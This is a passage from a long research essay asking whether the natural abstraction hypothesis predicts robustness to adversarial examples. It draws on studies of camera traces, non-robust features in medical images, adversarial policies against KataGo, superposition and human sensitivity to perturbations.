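In McDougall's version of the definition, the abstraction f(X) is a function of the animal, whereas a detector is a function of the picture. If f omits the hairs, two cats that differ only in their hairs have the same summary, but a detector may still give different outputs for two pictures that differ only in the pixels that the hairs influence. The detector's output usually matches f(X) on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make the two differ by altering the picture without changing the animal.

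In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Cameron Buckner uses interventions of this sort to help tell real features from artefacts. At one time, Buckner got visual migraines only when cycling through a certain forest in bright sun. A migraine was therefore an excellent sign of the forest, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

The only part of the exclusion argument that survives is a claim about the concept. Once a system has settled on "dog", the variable it passes on to its reasoning about dogs should not also depend on the faint pattern. Researchers can test this by looking for traces of such patterns in what a network passes on. The claim does not limit the evidence the network uses to settle on "dog".

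### Three origins of a faint pattern

A pixel-level pattern may reflect a fine detail of the object, an effect of the camera, file format or labelling process, or an accident of one trained network. These can all look like the same faint speckle to a person, but they differ in whether they recur under other conditions.

| Pattern | In another photograph | Through another sensor | At a later moment |
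|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of fur or tissue | Recurs in others of the same kind | Recurs if the sensor is sharp enough | Recurs |
| Trace of camera, compression or labelling | Recurs if the process is the same | Usually disappears | Recurs until someone changes the process |
| Accident of one network | No regular occurrence | No regular occurrence | The network stays sensitive to it until retraining |

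For fur, distance can't just mean physical distance. The DNA sequence of one tree carries information about trees on the far side of a continent, because they inherited it from common ancestors. The texture of a cat's fur recurs in other cats for the same reason, while the positions of its individual hairs do not. The distance criterion therefore excludes the positions but keeps the texture, which is one of many features that go with being a cat. For someone who knows the species, ordinary cat fur adds no information about the next cat, but texture that varies within a species can. A poodle's curls help predict its puppies' curls even for someone who knows that it is a dog, so they belong to a finer concept, the breed.

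Traces of cameras and file formats are easy to find in modern networks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained simple linear classifiers to predict from these numbers how each picture had been processed. With the best of the encoders trained to match images to captions, such as versions of CLIP, the classifiers told six levels of JPEG compression apart with over 80% accuracy. To test for traces of the camera, the team masked 95% of each picture to hide most of its subject. Classifiers could still identify the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance.

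These traces can also interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder to match the two pictures. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong candidates came from a different type of camera than the query picture, but their success rates could drop below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type.

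A camera's trace is information at a distance, since it recurs in other pictures from the same camera. But it belongs to the concept of that camera, not the concept of a dog, and it helps a classifier recognise dogs only if dogs and cameras happen to be correlated in the data. An encoder has to serve many purposes, so it is not in itself a failure if compression levels can be read from its output. The matching test result is harder to excuse, because there the camera distorts the encoder's measure of whether two pictures show the same thing, which the surviving part of the exclusion argument rules out. However, the effect is not universal. It was weakest in encoders trained without labels or captions on heavily altered copies of images, and when Ramos and colleagues added such alterations to the training of a caption-based model, its output contained less information about how images had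 been processed.

Accidents of one network carry no information about the animal or the camera. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example by constructing perturbations that do not transfer to other networks. An ideal detector would ignore such accidents only because they are useless as evidence, not because of the distance at which features are relevant.

### Who decides what is far away

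A reader's comment under *The Telephone Theorem* points out that the theorem fixes what someone wants to infer, the state of M₀, and moves the evidence further away. The exclusion argument instead fixes the object and moves the things someone wants to predict further away, which the theorem does not directly address. The theorem does address a classifier's situation, with the animal as M₀ and the picture as a later layer. Any pattern in the picture that depends on the animal is information about the animal that has already reached the picture.

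Whether the summary of a cat must include its fur texture depends partly on whether the camera's sensor counts as far from the cat. If it does, the summary must include whatever the sensor picks up, including the texture, because the definition requires one summary to serve every distant variable. If the sensor counts as near, the summary can leave out the texture, provided that nothing farther away depends on it.

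Digital copying poses a difficulty for the exclusion argument. Copying an image file preserves every pixel value, so after a thousand copies the faint pattern is as strong as it was at the start. This is a deterministic constraint in Wentworth's sense, as strict as the conservation of energy in a sealed box of gas. Along the chain of copies, a pattern that nobody can see counts as information at a distance. A defender of the argument can reply that this is the wrong chain for measuring distance. That seems reasonable, but the theorem allows any nested sequence of blankets and gives no reason to prefer another.

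Wentworth's slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* leave room for such choices, because they assign each variable its nearby variables in the set-up, before any calculation. They also describe it as an empirical finding that people can choose chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional. For photographs, these choices determine whether pixel-level features belong to the abstraction. A zoologist who wants to predict the behaviour of other animals will count the species as the abstraction and the camera's trace as noise. A forensic examiner who wants to link photographs to a particular phone will do the opposite. For an image classifier, whoever assembled the dataset has in effect made the choice, because training rewards the network only for predicting labels within that dataset. If a camera trace accompanies one label throughout the dataset, it is relevant across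 all the data the network was trained on. Critics have argued more generally that abstractions depend on the observer, and *Abstractions are not Natural* acknowledges an earlier post with nearly that title.

Buckner's account depends on purpose in the same way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a third category between signal and noise, the artefact, which helps with prediction but gets its form from the instrument or the processing. A lens flare helps a viewer locate the sun, though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Whether it counts as an artefact depends on what someone wants the picture for, and a film director may add flares deliberately.

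One of Buckner's remedies is triangulation, a practice from sociology in which researchers trust a result more if several quite different methods lead to it. Buckner proposes comparing machine learning methods, but a defender of the hypothesis could extend the idea to sensors and count a pattern as relevant at a distance only if many of them detect it. That would keep the texture of fur and exclude both camera traces and patterns peculiar to one network. This resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, but it is an added rule about which variables to compare. It also wouldn't guarantee that people can see the remaining patterns. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, which lets some birds see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people.

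### Which patterns do networks use?

If networks relied mainly on traces left by the camera or on accidental patterns, we could learn little from their fragility about how they represent animals. They might instead rely on fine traces of the animals, in which case they would be recognizing the human concept from evidence that people miss. Experiments so far only partly show which they rely on.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in about the simplest case available, linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh took the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and measured how useful and how robust each one was. None was clearly both useful and non-robust. The high-frequency directions, which capture fine detail, were less robust but also less useful.

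Goh could still build useful non-robust features out of these directions in two ways. An ensemble adds up many fragile features, each signed so that it correlates positively with the label. The sum is useful even though each feature is nearly useless alone, but it is still fragile, as with the ten thousand weak features in the previous section. A containment mixes one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the useless feature is uncorrelated with both the label and the robust feature and is easy to push by five standard deviations. An equal mixture, rescaled to standard deviation 1, has a correlation of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, with the label, so it is useful. But an attacker can move it by at least 5/√2, or about 3.5, standard deviations, which is more than enough to reverse it.

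A good predictor has reason to keep the fragile parts of an ensemble, because each helps a little in predicting the label. The fragile half of a containment doesn't help, so a better detector for the same concept would leave it out. In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues noted that containments can't explain the next-class experiment. The attack would flip only the useless half of each feature and leave the useful half paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images. Ensembles are therefore the better candidate explanation, but we still don't know whether their weak parts come from what was photographed, such as an animal's fur, or from the camera.

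In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon tested whether fragile features respond to parts of recognisable things. They trained two networks on relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. One network was trained with random target labels, and the other with a fixed permutation of the labels, which made the visible features misleading.

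They then tested both networks on images that should contain only robust features. To make each one, they started with a randomly chosen test image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained classifier's internal representation of it matched that of the picture they wanted to rebuild. If fragile features were unrelated to robust ones, the network with random labels should score about 10% on these images, the chance level for CIFAR-10, and the network with permuted labels should score below that.

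| L2 bound in training the classifier used for rebuilding | Random labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% |

The random-label scores are well above chance, but the leakage of robust features that Goh identified could account for some of that. The permuted-label scores don't have this problem, but they exceed chance by only one to four points. They are best read as a lower bound because the visible features pulled them down. The bottom rows are the most informative because a classifier trained against larger perturbations relies less on fragile patterns and is less likely to introduce them into the rebuilt images.

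So at least some fragile features respond to the same things as robust ones. The researchers give the dog's nose and the cat's whiskers as illustrations of what these things might be, but the experiment did not identify them. The random-label network scored 46.8% on ordinary test images, about 37 points above chance, but its advantage on the rebuilt images was only 11 to 13 points, roughly a third as large. The rest of the advantage could come from camera traces, or from details of the animals that the adversarially trained classifier had learned to ignore.

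Another result from the same study favours the hypothesis more directly. An ordinary network scored 58.3% on images rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network, but 79.9% on images rebuilt from a network trained to withstand perturbations of length 1/16. Some of this gap probably comes from quirks of the ordinary network that were carried into the rebuilt images. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong label also transferred far better when Springer and colleagues computed them on a slightly robust network than on an ordinary one. Networks therefore share some fragile features, but they seem to overlap more on sturdier ones.

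### When the label is a fact about tissue

Medical images offer a cleaner test than pet photographs of whether faint patterns reveal something about the object, because whether a sample contains fat or tumour is a fact about the tissue, while a pet photograph's label partly reflects what people find worth naming. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *MedMNIST v2*). They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, allowed perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and trained a new network on the perturbed images with their target labels. For comparison, they trained one network on the original images in the ordinary way and another adversarially. All scores are balanced accuracies,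 which give each class equal weight.

On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of bowel tissue, the network restricted to non-robust features scored 59.24%, where guessing would score 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it scored 81.62%, close to the adversarially trained network's 83.68%. Adversarial training, which discards fragile features, reached only 76.08% on PathMNIST, compared with 88.55% for ordinary training. A tissue classifier judged only by its accuracy on such images therefore benefits from using patterns that pathologists do not see.

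The advantage disappeared when the images changed in other ways. On PathMNIST test images corrupted by blur, noise, compression and the like, the ordinary network averaged 24.89% and the adversarially trained one 45.78%. The network restricted to non-robust features generally fell to just above chance, although it remained accurate on PneumoniaMNIST. These results do not establish whether the patterns come from the tissue or the scanner, because blur can erase tissue texture as easily as scanner traces. Mouton and colleagues used only random target labels, without the permuted-label control, so some of the 59.24% may be leakage from robust features.

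PathMNIST calls for particular caution because its images are smaller copies of images in the NCT-CRC-HE collection, as *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* notes, and Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) found in *NCT-CRC-HE* that those images were processed differently depending on tissue class. Many images of fat and background have heavy JPEG artefacts that suggest a quality setting of 30 to 60%, while the setting for debris and normal bowel lining seems to have been above 70%. A classifier given only the average red, green and blue values of each image classified 53.8% of the test images correctly, and one given a full colour histogram classified 82.2% correctly.

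Colour depends on the tissue as well as on processing, since different tissues take up stain differently. In *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) applied six standard methods of evening out the stain to a sample of 13,500 images. Accuracy from colour alone fell only from 82% to between 77% and 81%. Fat and background stayed easy to tell apart, which they attribute partly to real differences in the tissue. They also trained a classifier on measures of image distortion, which scored 55.4% on the published images, 56.7% when a filter left only coarse structure and 40.0% when a filter left only fine detail. They conclude that compression artefacts alone can't explain why some classes are so easy to recognise. That seems right, but fine detail does carry information about the class, since 40% is far above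 the 11% expected from guessing.

It is uncertain how much of this remains in the images that Mouton and colleagues used. JPEG compresses in blocks eight pixels wide, and shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels merges about seven pixels into one in each direction, so most of the visible blockiness has probably gone. Average colour survives the shrinking, but a shift of four brightness steps is probably too small to give one tissue the colour of another, so average colour is probably a mostly robust feature. Neither blockiness nor average colour is therefore a very good candidate for the fragile patterns, though subtler processing traces remain possible.

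The PathMNIST test images come from different patients than the training images, so the patterns do recur across patients. Mouton and colleagues did not test whether they also recur in images from another hospital's scanner, and they list independently collected data among the things still to try. If the patterns did recur there, they would very likely be traces of the tissue, and the network would be identifying the same tissue classes as pathologists do, but from patterns that no pathologist can detect. The patterns might also carry information beyond the tissue class, since the original slides come from a study on predicting patient survival. If the patterns disappeared with the new scanner, the network would have learned in part to recognise the laboratory that produced the images.

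## What would have to be added for the hypothesis to predict robustness?

A network that identified the same tissue classes as a pathologist in every hospital would share the pathologist's concepts, but it might still change its answer if someone altered each pixel's brightness by a few steps. To predict that it won't, a defender of the hypothesis has to add at least one premise. The three candidates are that training leads a learner to exactly the natural concept rather than a near-copy, that the learner detects this concept in a way that small input changes can't disturb, and that people are insensitive to the perturbations.

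### Near-copies of a concept

Wentworth has claimed that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another, so an approximate description is enough to identify one. If training also leads every learner to a natural abstraction, a network that has roughly the concept of a dog must have exactly that concept, and an attacker has no slightly wrong version to exploit.

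Discreteness does not follow from the theorems about natural latents. Suppose two yes-or-no variables disagree in one case in a thousand. Knowing either one leaves at most 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about the other. If the first is an approximate natural latent, so is the second, with redundancy errors at most 0.0114 bits larger and a mediation error at most 0.0228 bits larger. The near-copy is almost as natural as the original, so any reason for a learner to abandon it has to come from the training process.

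The best-known test comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat the open-source program KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. This adversary's only moves were to place stones or pass, like any player's, but it could also query a copy of KataGo's network. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

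The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. Every position is legal and a person can see the ring, so the case tests whether KataGo learned the right concept, not whether it is robust to imperceptible perturbations.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) argued about what KataGo's failure means for the hypothesis. The concept in question was a group's liberties, the empty points directly next to it. A group with no liberties left is captured. One commenter described natural abstractions as attractors to which any learner must converge, and called the failure "a strike against this version of the hypothesis". Liberties are a very clear concept in a game with very simple rules.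 KataGo had apparently learned something that matches them almost everywhere in normal play, but much weaker players could exploit the remaining difference to win.

A reply pointed out two simple ways to count liberties. One collects the empty points next to the group and counts each once. The other moves from stone to stone, adding up liberties without keeping track of which points it has already counted. The first is more elegant, but the second needs less memory. Both give the same count for groups that branch like a tree. On a ring, the second can go round and count the same points again, so six liberties become eighteen after three circuits.

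David Wu, who created KataGo, explained in the same thread why a network might learn the second method. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points, and running totals are easy to compute that way. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, too few for training to favour a more complicated method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, but nobody in the thread had traced the computation inside the network.

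Another commenter thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and that robustness training would bring it closer, but granted that the case weakens the claim of convergence. A different reader had the opposite intuition, that the flaw is itself a kind of natural abstraction in the much smaller space of KataGo's errors.

The two-methods reply explains the failure well, but it contradicts the premise. If two simple rules agree in more than 99.9% of cases and training can settle on either, then near-copies can be stable. Wu tested three other programs by hand, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and like KataGo they all badly misjudged this kind of position. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5% without any training against them. These programs converged, as the hypothesis predicts, but on the near-copy. They also learned in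 much the same way, by playing against themselves, so they are not a wide variety of learners.

If near-copies were unstable, a moderate number of corrective examples should push a network the rest of the way to the true concept. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later versions, including one they had put through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

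| Version attacked | KataGo's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, through a different flaw | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

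The defences made attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 steps. But the defences did not generalise well. The successful attacks on rings differed in ways that people find subtle, and people can handle the variants about equally easily, but a network that had learned to handle one variant still failed on the next. The network seems to have moved from one near-copy of the concept to another rather than learned the concept itself. The transformer's failure also counts against the narrow form of Wu's explanation, which depends on convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, or deep learning more generally.

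It is less clear whether the program lacks the concept or just reads it badly. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. But when Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one that differed only by a single stone breaking the ring, a few channels in one layer of KataGo's network responded very differently. Adversarial training changed the same channels. The network therefore responds to something correlated with the ring, though this doesn't show that it represents the ring as a unit.

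Strict discreteness is hard to maintain for these programs. Approximate discreteness may still hold, but an adversary can exploit small departures from exact discreteness. Even if discreteness were exact, it would protect the concept but not the detector, as in the earlier example of ten thousand weak features.

### Keeping small changes from moving the answer

The second premise concerns the route from the input to the concept. Suppose a detector computes a score g(x) and answers "dog" when the score is above zero. Let γ be the distance of the score from zero on a given picture, and let L be the most that the score can change per unit of L2 perturbation. No perturbation of length ε can then change the answer if

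L · ε < γ.

The score is the average of the ten thousand weak features, so L is 0.01. A typical score is 0.1 from zero, so the detector is safe against perturbations up to a length of 10, but the attack had a length of 20. To predict robustness, the hypothesis would need an added premise that keeps L small compared with γ, because it currently limits neither number.

One reason L might be large is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A network with 20 internal dimensions can give 20 concepts perpendicular directions, so that reading one picks up nothing from the others. If it has to store 100 concepts, some directions must overlap, and activity in one concept leaks into the reading of another, which is called interference. This works well when few concepts are active at once, because the leaks are then small and rarely coincide, but an attacker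 can make them do so.

If 100 concepts are represented as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.2 or more, where 1 would mean identical directions. Suppose every pair overlaps by about that much, some positively and some negatively. An attacker who changes 99 of the concepts by 0.05 each, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, moves the reading of the hundredth by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which is as much as switching that concept fully on.

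How serious this is depends on how one limits the attacker. If the bound applies to each input separately, as the L-infinity bound does, the overlaps make the reading about 21 times as sensitive as it would be with perpendicular directions. Under an L2 bound, the factor is only about 2.2, the square root of the number of concepts per dimension. Superposition would therefore have to be much denser to explain extreme fragility to L2 perturbations by itself.

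*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples after finding that toy networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension. The paper leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy networks changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Showing that superposition makes real classifiers fragile would also require changing the amount of superposition in one and measuring the effect on robustness.

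Adversarial training may reduce superposition by making networks drop non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Networks trained partly on perturbed inputs stored fewer features than ordinary ones, and the features they dropped tended to interfere more with the rest. To find out which kind of feature they were dropping, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones stood in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

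The result is this clean in large part because of the set-up. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 in this data, while no weak feature can exceed 0.2. The attacker could therefore change a weak feature by about five times its maximum value, so storing it was bound to be a liability. The four sparsity levels also come from the range where the two kinds of training differ consistently. Elimadi acknowledges that reconstructing artificial features is very different from classifying real images, and names real networks as the next test.

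The proposed causal order is more informative than the count. In Elimadi's account, adversarial training makes the network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. Superposition then falls partly because the network has become robust. Ilyas and colleagues traced the fragility to patterns in the data, and this account fits their results at least as well as it fits a theory in which interference causes the fragility.

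*Superposition as Lossy Compression* adds evidence against any simple link between superposition and fragility. It measures how many features a network effectively uses, and finds that adversarial training can increase this number while improving robustness. Whether the number rises or falls depends on task difficulty and network capacity. Superposition can hardly be the sole cause of fragility if a network can become more robust while using more features. The abstract of *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* makes the more modest claim that such interference can cause vulnerability, and offers it as a reason why attacks transfer.

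If interference causes much of the fragility, that does fairly little damage to the hypothesis. Two networks could hold all the concepts people have, store them in overlapping directions for lack of space, and both be easy to fool. If the concepts also overlapped in similar ways, the same attacks would work on both networks. The networks would still have converged on the same concepts, and their fragility would come from how they stored them. But removing the interference would not make every network robust. The detector for ten thousand weak features stores a single concept, so nothing interferes with it, and it fails because the evidence it relies on is fragile. The encoding premise therefore has to cover the evidence a network uses to detect a concept as well as how it stores the concept.

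### Perturbations made for networks and shown to people

Experiments have found that people are not entirely insensitive to these perturbations. A defender therefore can't simply assume that people are not fooled by them and conclude that a network that converges on the human way of seeing should not be fooled either.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed the results to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice but not enough to change the answer of someone with time to look.

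People made more mistakes on these pictures than on the originals. To check that the perturbations weren't just spoiling the image, the researchers also tested pictures with the perturbation flipped upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. Most participants were less accurate with the upright version. In another condition neither label was correct, so someone might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three groups of pictures, people chose the perturbation's target label more than half the time.

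*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. Participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with inverted ones, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The effect on networks was much larger. Two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had left out of the original ten correctly classified 85% to 95% of the pictures with inverted perturbations, but only 6% to 17% of those with upright ones.

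Experiments with brief viewing or visible perturbations don't show what happens under normal conditions, so Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of 2 to 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In their most convincing experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of one picture, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they had to pick the more cat-like version and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would pick the same version in both cases, so that preference can't explain choices that change with the question.

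Across all perturbation sizes, people chose the version that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a perturbation of just 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. A network not used to make the perturbations agreed with them on 85.3% of comparable trials. That is 35.3 points above chance, about 18 times the human margin of 2 points. When people classified a single perturbed picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

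Earlier work, such as the label-guessing experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found much larger agreement but often used synthetic images or obvious alterations. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the importance of this agreement. In its experiments, agreement was weak and varied between participants and images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Controlling for these factors reduced agreement to near chance. This criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, where both versions show the same object in almost the same colours, but it is a good reason not to combine the two kinds of result.

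The premise is therefore roughly true only if it means that people keep their answers, not that they are unaffected. Even that needs qualifying, because all these perturbations were made for networks. An attacker can use a network's weights to search for the most damaging change, but nobody can do that with a brain. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks. Alternatively, feedback connections in the brain might make people more robust. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

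The small human effect also mildly supports Wentworth's hypothesis. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical structure in natural images. So people do detect some of the patterns that only networks seemed to detect, though clearer evidence normally outweighs them in human vision. People and networks may differ less in which patterns they detect than in how much weight they give them. But the hypothesis doesn't include the claim that learners converge on the same weighting, and without that claim, human robustness gives no reason to expect networks to be robust.

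### The full conditional

On its own, the hypothesis predicts that networks and people will share approximately the same concepts on ordinary inputs, but it does not limit the effect of a perturbation. If exact discreteness were added, the shared concept would also be right in rare but visible situations, such as rings of stones in Go. A network would still need a detector that works in those situations, and it could fail when someone changes the pixels imperceptibly.

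With the encoding premise, the network's answer on each picture does not change under any perturbation smaller than γ/L. This is worst-case robustness, but it does not depend on the hypothesis, because a network whose concepts no person could recognise would be just as robust with the same γ and L. The hypothesis adds only that the stable answers are about things people have words for.

To derive robustness from convergence itself, a defender of the hypothesis has to assume that networks come to weigh evidence as people do, and also adopt the weaker reading of human insensitivity. Together, these assumptions predict that a network would be about as robust as a person to perturbations computed on other networks. Small perturbations would shift its close choices by a few percentage points and rarely change a clear classification. The assumptions give no prediction for perturbations computed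 against the network itself, which are the usual test, because nobody has been able to run the same test on a person.

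## Does limited data excuse the reliance?

A defender of the hypothesis can argue that networks would weigh evidence as people do if they had enough data. The missing data could be more photographs, perturbed photographs, or some kind of experience other than photographs. Each shortage explains some adversarial examples. But when a fragile pattern does predict the label, more photographs of the same kind make a good learner rely on it more.

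### Too few examples to place the boundary

The earlier example of ten thousand weak features shows that a learner can do well on ordinary inputs with far less data than it needs to resist an attack. Suppose the learner does not know in advance whether each feature correlates positively or negatively with the label. It multiplies every training example by its label, averages the results, and uses these averages as weights. The true value of each weight is 0.1. With ten examples, the typical error in a weight is about 0.3, three times the true value. These errors largely cancel on a new input, but an attacker who knows the weights can make them add up.

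| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Attacker moves each feature by up to 0.05 | Attacker moves each feature by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% | about 0% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 79% | about 0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | about 0% |
| Unlimited | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 0% |

The learner fails against the weaker attacker only because it has too little data, and a hundred examples are enough to fix that, but no number of examples helps against the stronger attacker.

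A better learning method would not close the gap. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied data of this form, with the noise set so that a single example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. They proved that the number of examples needed to resist a fixed-size change to each feature grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With too few examples, every learning method does about as badly under attack as random guessing, however much computing power it has.

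They found a similar gap in real images. A network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 learned to withstand attacks on nearly all its training images, but its accuracy on new images was 47% under attack, compared with about 87% when the images were unaltered. On house-number photographs, with more than 600,000 training images available, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. The gap on CIFAR-10 seems to have narrowed since. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report 61.6% under attack for an adversarially trained network, though they used a somewhat different attack.

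The amount of data needed also depends on what the learner assumes. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second kind of data, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust, but one that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A similar rounding step made networks more robust on images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but had no noticeable effect on CIFAR-10. Wentworth expects data to outweigh a learner's starting assumptions, but this may take much more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy.

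Even a very simple concept can be hard to learn exactly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A single number, the point's distance from the centre, determines its class. One of their networks squares a point's coordinates along 500 axes, multiplies each square by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the point as outer if the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every weight lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1.

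After training on a million points, this network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet 325 of its 500 weights were outside the permitted range. A typical point is spread over all the axes, so the weights that are too high offset those that are too low. But if one weight is 1.2, the point where that axis meets the inner sphere gets a total of 1.2, and the network misclassifies it as being on the outer sphere. Such points are on the inner sphere, so they could appear in natural data, but they almost never do.

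When Gilmer and colleagues instead gave this network fresh points throughout training, 50 million in all, every weight ended up in range and the errors disappeared. A defender of the hypothesis would hope for this result, since more data turned a near-copy of the concept into the exact concept. But a more conventional network trained on as many points still had errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

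More data also improves robustness only slowly in this setting. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for a given error rate. By their approximation, the limit is about 0.10 when the error rate is 1%, and only about 0.23 when it is one in 10 million. The post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would not need a million points to notice that they all have one of two lengths.

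Photographs are probably not much like these spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues describe a set of errors that would cover 1% of the data and still be 6.59 away on average, while a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors can therefore be rare without being close. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

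### No examples off the natural distribution

Even an unlimited supply of photographs may not determine how a classifier answers on perturbed ones. Suppose each picture is a point (u, v), and natural pictures always have v = 0, with u at least 1 for cats and at most −1 for dogs. The rules "cat if u > 0" and "cat if u + 100v > 0" both classify every natural picture correctly. But an attacker can reverse the second rule's answer for a cat at u = 1 by lowering v by a little more than 0.01. More natural pictures wouldn't help choose between the rules, because v is 0 in all of them. Ordinary training on these pictures leaves a linear classifier's weight on v at its starting value, unless the training method also shrinks unused weights.

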